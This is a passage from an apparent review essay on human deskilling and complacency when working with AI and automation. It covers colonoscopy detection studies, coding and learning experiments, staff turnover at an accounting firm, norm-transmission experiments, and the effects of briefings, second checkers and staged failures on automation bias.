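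Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from the waiting list. If so, the doctors may not have been much busier overall, because the study counted only diagnostic examinations, not screening ones. But patients from a waiting list may differ from the earlier ones in ways nobody recorded. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching,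 so they could not check whether anyone had rushed.

The study had no clinics that went without AI over the same months, so it cannot rule out a general decline. Budzyń and colleagues kept the period short because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in six months for reasons other than AI. Osmani used the same reasoning to question whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

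Regression to the mean may also explain some of the drop. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably have a more ordinary three months next, with or without AI. The two clinics with the highest starting rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest drops. The same effect may explain why the five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

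Budzyń and colleagues accept many of these points in their reply to critics, printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In the reply, they call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. Sánchez classes such evidence as a "signal", his term for a claim that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

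The study is fairly good evidence that unaided detection fell at these clinics. It is weaker evidence that the AI was responsible, and weaker still that the doctors had lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which readers' detection worsened when they expected AI support. A doctor who has come to rely on AI might search less thoroughly even when working without it. She could quickly reverse that loss of effort if she knew about it, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

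### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

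The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Some of them did far fewer examinations in the last phase than others, and after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the first and last rates were about the same, so the AI had helped these doctors only while they had it, and using it had not reduced their skill.

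Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling might therefore disappear once the tool is gone, which would fit Osmani's suggestion about habits. Yuichi Mori co-authored both studies.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Its doctors, like the Polish ones, worked with and without AI during the same period. Across 4,712 patients over three years, their unaided detection did not decline. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss. Okumura and colleagues also caution, in *Reply to Henry and East*, that the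 studies differ too much in period, population and method for definite conclusions.

The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses as a test of deskilling. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and not come to depend on it. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used a similar tool. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because its false alarms distracted them, while early-career doctors often responded to every alert. The sample was small, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

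The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it could also have missed a decline in finding smaller ones, which may be where the Polish loss occurred. Three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Even so, the trial's results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, at least for polyps of 5 millimetres or more.

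*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right. The Polish result may be real, but nobody has replicated it yet, and none of these studies shows experienced doctors permanently losing the ability to find polyps.

### Learning something new with an AI assistant

The Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so these studies show little about people who learn the job with AI from the first day. The clearest experiment on learning comes from programming.

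Researchers at Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task with a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. Lenharo reports that on a later quiz about what they had learned, engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which they would need to do to check an assistant's work.

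The AI group also did not finish significantly faster, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews this trial and several others.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so their evidence that the assistant lowered scores is much stronger than the Polish study's evidence that AI lowered the detection rate. The participants were also professionals. People usually worry about never-skilling in students and trainees, but an experienced engineer who lets an assistant handle an unfamiliar library may also fail to learn it, and software engineers have to learn new libraries throughout their careers.

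The trial covered only one task and one quiz, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library, or whether such small gaps add up over ten years. The quiz also didn't test whether people would miss a real fault in code the assistant had written. An engineer who scores badly on a quiz might still find the fault by running the program and looking up what she doesn't remember.

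### Explanations or answers

After the trial, the researchers watched recordings of the engineers' screens and sorted the engineers by how they had used the assistant. Those who engaged with the material while using it tended to learn the material, while those who delegated the work tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant. People who ask for explanations may be more curious or capable to begin with, so the comparison cannot show that the delegators would have learned more if they had asked questions.

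A similar difference appears in a trial where AI helped people learn overall. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who studied with AI did better on a later test taken without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller advantage remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. The same review describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved people's immediate results but worsened their later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

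Two other experiments varied how people could use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, made AI help cheap for some participants and expensive for others. Nobody had help in the first and last phases, between which average scores rose by 1.95 points for people who never had AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help reducing practice, but the evidence is weak, and the gap between cheap help and no AI could well be due to chance. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor that made students complete the reasoning steps themselves. They learned more than students in an active classroom, and in less time. Because the tutor limited how much students could delegate, their choices explain less of the result, but the trial compared the tutor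 with a class, not with an AI that simply gave answers.

These experiments are consistent with Bainbridge's point that people learn what works by trying things and seeing the results. A person who asks for a hint still has to try something, while one who asks for the answer can skip that step.

Long-term evidence is scarcer. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked in their practice records for a pattern linked to AI use. Among ordinary users, those who showed it more strongly improved more slowly. This link did not appear among users who had taken part in major competitions, and some of them who had shifted towards the pattern did better in events where AI was forbidden. The paper suggests that qualifying for these competitions selects people who use AI to support their practice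 rather than replace it. The study is observational, and users who were losing interest may have both practised less and used more AI. But it illustrates why AI-assisted work is a poor guide to skill, since two programmers can submit equally good solutions when only one could have written hers without AI.

Doctors have the same worry about trainees. An editorial described in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that trainees could rely on polyp-detecting AI in a way that hides their lack of skill until they have to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues say that evidence on less experienced doctors remains scarce, but Okumura's group cites a retrospective study reporting that trainees who used the AI early in their training later performed better colonoscopies.

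### Are some skills safe to lose?

Van de Sande and colleagues argue in their letter that the Polish doctors may have been reallocating skill. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about the polyps she finds. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots, and say reallocation becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing, degraded or misleading.

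A missing tool is the easiest of these to plan for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations. With AI they find them in 32%, but their unaided rate drops to 22%. The clinic still finds adenomas in more examinations than it did before AI if the tool is working for over 60% of examinations. If it breaks down only a few days a year, the loss of unaided skill does little harm. The tool's ordinary misses don't change this, because the 32% already accounts for them.

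There is evidence that the benefit of AI can outweigh a loss of skill. Calafiore reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. If doctors' skill declined at the hospitals with AI, the AI more than made up for it in the examinations studied, but the study did not measure how those doctors performed without it.

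The calculation assumes that the AI keeps working as well as it did at first. If it gets worse, perhaps because the clinic buys new cameras or starts to see different patients, the 32% could fall without anybody knowing why. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model without realizing how many cases it missed, and their staff had presumably learned to recognize sepsis without it. Doctors who had never worked unaided would have even less to compare the tool with. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinics record detection with and without AI separately. This would provide a comparison, but only if some of their doctors still examine patients without AI.

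Flying by hand and checking an autopilot take different skills. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. A pilot needs those skills to fly the aircraft after the autopilot has disconnected. To recognize that an engaged autopilot is doing the wrong thing, she has to know what the aircraft should be doing and compare that with the instruments. She could keep one ability and lose the other, so a test of how smoothly she flies by hand doesn't measure whether she would notice the fault. The officers of the Royal Majesty needed to compare two positions and question whether a buoy was the one they expected, which did not depend on how well they could steer.

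The comparison with calculators is limited for the same reason. Someone who can no longer multiply large numbers by hand can still tell that 48 times 21 is not 100,000, because she knows roughly how large the answer should be. But the skills of producing an answer and checking it are much closer in polyp detection, because a doctor can catch a polyp the AI has missed only by finding it herself.

In the US study, AI was not associated with finding more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, subtle growths that can become cancer. Another letter about the Polish study, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, cites eye-tracking research in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when they had AI. If endoscopists search less because the AI reliably marks adenomas, they may overlook serrated lesions that it does not mark. Budzyń and colleagues left these lesions out of their detection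 rate, and agree that the loss might have been larger had they included them.

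## What happens to trust when experienced staff leave and newcomers take over?

The colonoscopy studies measured what happens to doctors who stay in their jobs and work with AI. A clinic's reliance on a tool can also change when its staff changes, but there is little direct evidence of this. The closest field study, of an accounting firm, relies on interviews held after the firm had withdrawn the tool. Psychologists have run experiments in which newcomers replaced the members of a group one by one, but those groups had no automated tool. Researchers have also studied how trust in an AI passes between teammates, but not what remains of it after a teammate leaves.

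Turnover could change how much a team relies on an AI tool in three ways. Newcomers may rely on it more or less than the people they replace (a composition effect). The team may lose its shared memory of how the tool has failed. And newcomers have to learn how far to rely on the tool, either from the remaining colleagues or from the tool's record. These changes need different remedies, since a written list of past failures can make up for lost memory but not for a lost ability to read a scan.

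### The composition effect

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 mammograms and gets 200 of them wrong. In the mammography experiment with three levels of experience, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced ones 19.8%. At those rates, a team of very experienced readers would let about 109 of the 200 errors through, and a team of inexperienced readers about 160. If beginners replaced half of the very experienced team, about 135 errors would get through, although no individual had changed. In general, if inexperienced readers handle a share s of the mammograms, then

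errors let through = 200 × [0.545 × (1 − s) + 0.802 × s]

Each tenth of the work that passes from veterans to beginners adds about five errors.

A manager who sees only the team's total of missed errors could easily mistake the effect of turnover for growing complacency. For example, a team of five veterans and five beginners might let 135 errors through. If three beginners then replace three of the veterans, the total rises to about 147, even if the seven people who stay each become two percentage points better at catching the AI's errors. The manager may then lecture the staff about complacency, although those who stayed have improved.

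Faster turnover also lets more errors through. Suppose a reader counts as very experienced after ten years, every vacancy goes to a beginner, and everyone is equally likely to leave. If 5% of the staff leave each year, about 40% of the team will eventually have less than ten years' service, and 130 errors will get through. At 10% turnover, the figures are 65% and 142 errors, and at 20% they are 89% and 155 errors. High turnover therefore permanently raises the number of missed errors by keeping the share of less experienced staff high, even if each newcomer would become an excellent checker by staying long enough.

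These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict results in a hospital. The very experienced group was tiny, and the AI in the experiment was wrong far more often than the one in the example. Veterans might stop looking closely at a tool that fails only once in 50 cases. An error here means a wrong category on a standard scale, which is often less serious than a missed cancer. Many hospitals also have a second reader.

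When the AI's suggestions were correct, the very experienced radiologists were only 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the difference is real, replacing the whole team would add about 255 mistakes on the 9,800 mammograms the AI had read correctly, five times as many as the 51 it would add on the 200 it had misread. With a tool this reliable, the total effect of turnover therefore depends mostly on a difference too small for the experiment to measure.

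Replacing veterans with newcomers can also change a team's error rate without any difference in trust. In the earlier example of a tool that was right 98% of the time, the newcomers trusted it slightly less on average than the veteran did. A team of beginners could report the same trust in its AI as the veterans did and still miss more errors, because fewer of its members can recognize a wrong answer.

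### What a team forgets

A hospital could avoid most of the composition effect by filling its vacancies with experienced radiologists from elsewhere. But they would not know how this AI tends to fail, and they might take a long time to find out. Suppose one kind of failure occurs once in 1,000 cases. A radiologist who has handled 200 cases has an 18% chance of having encountered it. Among ten radiologists with 200 cases each, the chance that at least one has encountered it is 86%. Most of what anyone knows about a tool's rare failures must therefore come from other people who noticed them and mentioned them. If the only person who noticed a failure leaves without telling anyone, the hospital loses that knowledge.

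A Finnish accounting firm, known by the pseudonym AccComp, let much of its knowledge become concentrated in one person. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) describe the case. The work was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machinery and vehicles lose value. It is difficult in Finland because the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and unadjusted differences build up over the years.

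In 2008 the firm adopted software that calculated the depreciation and filled in the tax forms. It worked very well, and questions from the tax authorities, once routine, almost stopped. The accountants began to submit the software's reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax agency did ask a question, an accountant called Mary in the study pasted in the reply the software suggested. The software could show the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at it.

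Managers had seen some need to preserve the knowledge, so they appointed one accountant as the "key user", who took outside courses and then taught the rest of the team. But they encouraged the others to take outside courses without requiring it, and they never tested what anyone knew. Amy, who had joined around when the software arrived, remembered losing interest during the internal sessions because the software already handled the rules. Rinta-Kahila describes a loop in which reliance on the software improved the firm's results, good results gave managers less reason to enforce training, and weaker training made the staff more reliant on the software.

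In 2015 the firm moved to a single accounting system that did not automate this work. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. The old software had been allocating certain depreciation differences automatically, and the accountants had not realized that it did this or that the differences needed to be allocated at all. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to correct the accounts.

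The accountants who remained could not do the work by hand, but for different reasons. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, had forgotten how. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that Amy had never done it before the software came, a case of never-skilling. Sue's experience had not made her more watchful than Amy while the software was running. She told the interviewers that there had been no danger, because it worked. Although she remembered the job before the software, she had no memory of the software failing that she could have used to warn Amy.

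Whether the accountants were complacent, as the researchers say, is also debatable. By the researchers' account, the software made no mistakes, so its failure rate gave the accountants little reason to check. But because they didn't check, they lost the understanding they would need if the software went away. Weighing the effort of each check against the errors it catches leaves out that benefit of checking.

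The case is better evidence about lost knowledge than about trust. The key user left after the firm had abandoned the software, so the departure could not have changed how much staff relied on it. The researchers interviewed 13 people at the firm but identified only three who had used both the old system and the new one, and those three described their past behaviour from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before or after. It is also uncertain how long the firm used the software, since the first paper gives over a decade and the second gives seven years.

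Still, relying on one key user is risky. If everyone has a 10% chance of leaving each year, a sole key user has about a 52% chance of leaving within seven years, while the chance that two key users both leave in that time is about 27%. This assumes that departures are independent of each other and of what happens to the tool. At AccComp, however, the key user left because of the same decision that suddenly made their knowledge necessary.

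The accountants recovered some of the knowledge by studying old client records and working out how the software had produced its figures. They also wrote manuals, which they could use to teach new employees. The second officer of the Royal Majesty also had manuals. Manuals can preserve knowledge of how a system works, but they help with failures only if someone has recorded those failures in them.

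### Learning from colleagues

Newcomers who have never seen a tool fail can still base their trust in it on that of a colleague who has. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment on how trustworthy people considered an AI teammate, and an observational study of how people behaved towards an AI teammate with a physical body. In both studies, a human teammate's view of the AI or trust in it strongly predicted the participant's own. The link disappeared when participants considered the human teammate less trustworthy.

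The observational study is weaker evidence that trust spreads between people, because two people who watch the same AI may agree about it simply from having seen the same things. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) addressed this problem by having 42 people play a resource-allocation game with an AI and a second teammate, whom the researchers had trained to express high, neutral or low trust. But the study examined how trust shows up in the words teammates share, not whether anyone caught more of the AI's errors.

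Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team of humans and AI. They concluded that both trust and distrust can spread, particularly from someone the others consider trustworthy. If that holds at work, newcomers will learn most from respected veterans, even if those veterans misjudge the tool. Sue, who saw no reason to check, would have been a natural person for Amy to follow.

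In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell tested how long a group keeps a norm after the people who started it have left. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Without outside influence, people judged the movement to be about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell had confederates in each group claim that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one at a time with ordinary participants, who went on to influence later newcomers.

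Later researchers emphasize different parts of the result. Baum, Richerson and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, point out that the exaggerated estimates lasted for several rounds of replacement after the last confederate left. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, stress how sharply the estimates fell back towards the usual level. Both can be right, because the norm weakened gradually as each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to what people would see for themselves.

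MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the norm had collapsed because it was so far-fetched. They ran a similar experiment with teenage boys in groups of four, in which confederates gave estimates of either 9–15 inches or 15–21 inches. After each round of 30 judgements per person, one member left and a newcomer joined. The table shows the percentage of the groups' judgements that still fell within the confederates' range.

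| Round after the last confederate left | Range of 9–15 inches | Range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each round, then by the fourth round nobody in the group had ever sat with a confederate. Yet 72% of judgements fell within the milder range, compared with 5% for the more extreme one. Only two groups tested each range, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between them is very large.

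The same process could wear down a habit of checking. Suppose veterans check 50% of a tool's outputs because they remember a serious failure, while newcomers left to themselves would settle at 10% because they have seen none. If each new cohort keeps 80% of the gap between what it is taught and what it would do alone, the rate after n complete replacements of the staff is

10% + 40% × 0.8ⁿ

The cohorts would check 42%, 36%, 30%, 26% and 23% of outputs. No cohort would seem much more careless than the one that taught it, but by the fifth, the team would do less than half the original checking. These numbers are invented, and a real team would replace its members unevenly. If a tool caused visible harm, the checking rate might jump back up.

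Laborious checks may be the first to disappear when staff are replaced. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three people, without conferring, each had to offer a number so that the three numbers added up to a target. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a difficult one, then replaced the members one at a time over 11 generations, explaining the assigned procedure to every newcomer. Even so, the groups with a difficult procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. The groups with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although other procedures were just as easy.

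The number of people who arrive at once might also matter. MacNeil and Sherif recall that enlisted men in the US Army once addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" When the Second World War brought in many conscripts, the old soldiers at first had some success imposing the custom, but after about a year of war few others still used it. The newcomers had other reasons to drop it, including a better chance of becoming officers themselves, so the size of the intake is only part of the explanation.

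All this concerns customs with few practical consequences, and the moving-light task has no right answer. People depend more on each other when they have little other evidence. MacNeil and Sherif contrast the task with Solomon Asch's experiments, where participants compared the lengths of lines and could see which answer was correct. There, a unanimous group giving wrong answers influenced only about 37% of judgements. By the same reasoning, colleagues should have more influence on how much a radiologist relies on AI, since it may take years to find out whether the AI was right, than on how much a programmer does, who can run the code and see it crash.

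Baum and colleagues tested groups whose choices affected their earnings. Groups of four students repeatedly chose between two kinds of word puzzle, and every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced one member. A red puzzle paid each person 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a compulsory pause of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. A puzzle took about a minute to solve, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. Blue paid about 12.5 cents a minute with a one-minute pause, 8.3 with a two-minute pause and 6.3 with a three-minute pause.

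With the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, even though blue paid more immediately. With the two-minute pause, most groups preferred red, but less consistently. With the one-minute pause, blue was slightly better, but the groups preferred it only weakly and their choices kept shifting. So a group can pass on a sensible habit when the difference between good and bad choices is fairly easy to notice. A tool failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases is much harder to notice than a three-minute wait, especially if staff never learn about most of the failures.

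### When newcomers rely on the tool less, or inherit distrust

Turnover can also lead newcomers to rely too little on a tool. Veterans may remember an early version that raised constant false alarms, and pass their suspicion on to people who have only used a much better one. Newcomers would then reject correct advice because of failures that no longer occur. In that case, the team may make better decisions once its most respected sceptic leaves and people forget the old failures.

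Operators who doubt a new system can come to trust it if it performs well. In *Operator Experiences on Working in Screen-Based Control Rooms*, Salo, Laarni and Savioja interviewed 28 operators at five Finnish power plants that had replaced some or all of their old wall panels with computer screens and more automation. Some operators had less than two years' experience and others had over 20. Operators had doubted the new systems beforehand, but came to trust them when disturbances were rare. Salo and colleagues saw few signs of over-trust, though some operators waited for alarms while others actively looked for trouble. These findings rely on the operators' descriptions of their own work, and people who have missed something may not know it.

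At three of the plants, the new systems also left newcomers with fewer colleagues to learn from, because one operator now ran a whole plant or unit that two or three had previously run together. A trainee who sits alone in a control room has nobody to copy and has to rely mainly on formal training and the automation's past performance. Staff cuts that follow automation may therefore weaken colleagues' influence, whether good or bad, even before any veteran retires.

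Newcomers can also bring knowledge and standards from elsewhere that give them a reason to question what a team has come to accept. Carol, who ran the unit at AccComp, had been with the firm for only three years when the interviews began, but she knew fixed-asset accounting very well. When she asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report. Carol said this was completely against her principles. Knowing the work did not guarantee scepticism, though. John, an experienced specialist who joined in 2008 to manage the introduction of the software, also knew the work well when he arrived, yet he was enthusiastic about the software and later described the team's trust in it as extremely solid.

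Newcomers' trust in a tool may depend more on the conditions when they join than on how junior they are. Donna had been at AccComp for a year when she was interviewed, so she joined around the time the software disappeared or soon after. She described matching and verifying figures as a necessary part of the job that made her notice her own mistakes. Amy had also started as a newcomer, but she joined while the software was taking over the work, and she saw little reason to learn the work herself. This compares only two people's remarks, and Donna spoke after the firm had discovered its errors, when anyone would probably have praised checking.

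*Understanding aviation operators' variability in advanced systems* (Papanikou, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap between older and newer generations of pilots and air traffic controllers. It combined qualitative research on 46 participants with quantitative research on 70 to study changes among these operators. Participants viewed advanced systems positively but were concerned about skills, training and workload. The gap does not establish that younger pilots rely more on automation and, as with the radiologists, it may reflect years of practice rather than generation.

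Even wary newcomers may end up relying heavily on a tool if there are too few of them. *From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation in which a worker gives an AI the work that exceeds the hours they can or will put in. How much they give it also depends on trust. In some scenarios, lower trust at the start led to more use of the AI. This result comes from a simulation rather than from observing workers, but the link with workload is plausible, and turnover often leaves posts vacant for a time. If two members of a team of ten leave, the remaining eight each have 25% more to do. On the attention account, they will check the tool less, even if they trust it no more than before and no newcomer has arrived.

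### Who will be there to replace the veterans?

The examples so far assume that a beginner fills each vacant post, but in an interview with Lenharo, Rinta-Kahila expects AI to take over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers. He warns that without hands-on experience, the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of their work, and he says the same of accounting and law. This is a forecast, and his study of AccComp concerned software that followed accounting rules, not current AI.

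If employers respond by hiring fewer beginners, the composition effect will at first run in the opposite direction. The mammography team that loses 10% of its staff each year and replaces them with beginners lets through 142 of the AI's 200 errors. If the hospital stops hiring because the AI has reduced the work, everyone who remains ten years later will have at least ten years' service, and at the rates in the experiment only 109 errors will get through. The hospital might conclude that working with AI had made its readers more careful, when the improvement came from no longer having beginners on the team.

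By then, though, only about 35% of the original staff remain, and everyone has at least ten years' experience. When these readers retire, the hospital will have to recruit experienced people from elsewhere or start again with beginners. If other hospitals have also stopped training beginners, few experienced people will be available. A team of only beginners would let 160 errors through and would have no veterans to teach them how the tool fails.

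## Do training, accountability or a second checker reduce complacency?

A team with no veterans left needs another way to learn a tool's weaknesses, such as training. But simply practicing the task more doesn't seem to reduce complacency. In 2001, Singh and colleagues found that up to 60 minutes of extra practice did not reduce it, as the attention account predicts. An hour is too short to show what years of practice would do, but experienced pilots and controllers also become complacent, which suggests that years are not enough either.

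### Warnings, prompts and briefings

In an experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested three ways of briefing participants. All of them heard the same warning about the aid as in her earlier experiment. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. She told a third group to verify every instruction and also taught them about automation bias, explaining that people over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction from the aid.

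The briefing on automation bias made a detectable difference, but the order to verify and the prompt did not. Participants who received the briefing followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) among those told only that they could check and 3.31 (55%) among those told they had to. The briefing did not reduce omission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the experiment, reports the same conclusion.

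Skitka reports that the briefing also worked better than the plain order to verify, but the difference was only 0.72 errors, and scores within each group varied so much that it could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that an explanation and an order together worked better than a reminder that checking was possible. The experiment counted errors rather than checks, so it cannot show whether people ignored the order to verify or looked at the gauges without registering what they showed.

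The briefing probably reduced commission errors because the aid's instruction is a cue to check. A student who remembers the briefing only has to glance at the right gauge when an instruction appears. To avoid an omission error, she has to keep watching the gauges without a prompt while also tracking a moving target, and knowing about the problem does not give her more attention for doing both.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is correct if "prevent" means eliminate, since the briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But cutting such errors by a third would justify a few minutes' briefing in most workplaces.

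Whether professionals would benefit is less clear. In *Aircrews and automation bias*, Mosier (2001) tested a similar briefing and similar prompts with professional aircrews in a simulated cockpit, and neither had any effect. The best predictors of pilots' performance were how they did on a comparison flight and how important each event was. The pilots may already have known most of what was in the briefing. In medicine, flawed recommendations from ChatGPT misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

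### A second person watching

Skitka's experiment also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The pairs were as likely as the solo students to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions.

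If two people watch independently, the pair misses an event only when both people miss it, so a second person should help a great deal. The overall rate of missed events was 31%. If the pairs had watched independently, that average could have come from solo students missing about 43% of events and pairs missing about 19%. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large.

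One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that people make less effort when they share a job. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. But the multiplication problems also competed for the co-pilot's attention, as the tracking did for the pilot's. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught many more of the aid's failures.

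Another reason is that both people were using the same aid. When it announces nothing, it gives neither of them a cue to look. Let m be the chance that each person misses a failure, and k the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that both people always miss the same ones. Then

chance that both miss it = m² + k × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 40% of failures and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 28%. With a correlation of 1, it misses 40%, so the second checker adds nothing. The officers of the Royal Majesty all used the same receiver, so the correlation between their errors was close to 1. An officer who had worked only from the Loran-C would have provided an independent check.

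Mosier found that automation bias persisted in professional crews too, and that pilots still falsely remembered signs of an engine fire even with a colleague beside them. Skitka notes that the companion study with pilots included no solo pilots, so researchers could compare the crews only with pilots from earlier work. The student experiment is therefore stronger evidence about whether a second person helps.

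These results concern two people who sit together, see the same advice and have other work to do, so they do not show that second checkers are useless. A second reader who examines a scan without seeing the AI's output or the first reader's opinion works under very different conditions. However, this takes as long as a full reading, and the hospital may have bought the AI to save that time.

### Letting people see the tool fail

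The Berlin researchers took a more direct approach and made the aid fail during training. In one experiment, 24 participants learned to look after the simulated life-support system. The researchers warned everyone that the aid might be wrong, but only half received wrong diagnoses during training. Verifying a diagnosis required opening certain readings, and the researchers measured complacency by the share of those readings a participant opened before ordering a repair. A score of 1 meant a complete check, and 0 meant that the participant had accepted the diagnosis without opening any.

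People who had experienced the aid's wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they still did not check everything they needed to. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, 21% of all participants, or about five people, followed it. Because so few people made this error, the experiment is weak evidence on whether the training helped people catch wrong diagnoses.

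The larger Berlin experiment, with 88 students, offers some support for this, since those who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues also found that a failure affected trust and complacency more than correct advice did. This suggests that a few staged failures could reduce complacency more than a long period of trouble-free practice.

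Seeing wrong diagnoses in training did not make people look at the system any more often while the aid was reporting no fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite case, where the aid's alarm failed during training but its diagnoses were always right. Twenty-three engineering students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten. The researchers had students write down every fault and gave them feedback to make sure they realized the aid had missed some.

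In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The researchers counted how many readings students opened in the two minutes before each fault, while the aid indicated that all was well. They recorded an omission error if a student did not respond to an unreported fault before conditions in the capsule became critical.

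| | Only warned that the aid could fail | Saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
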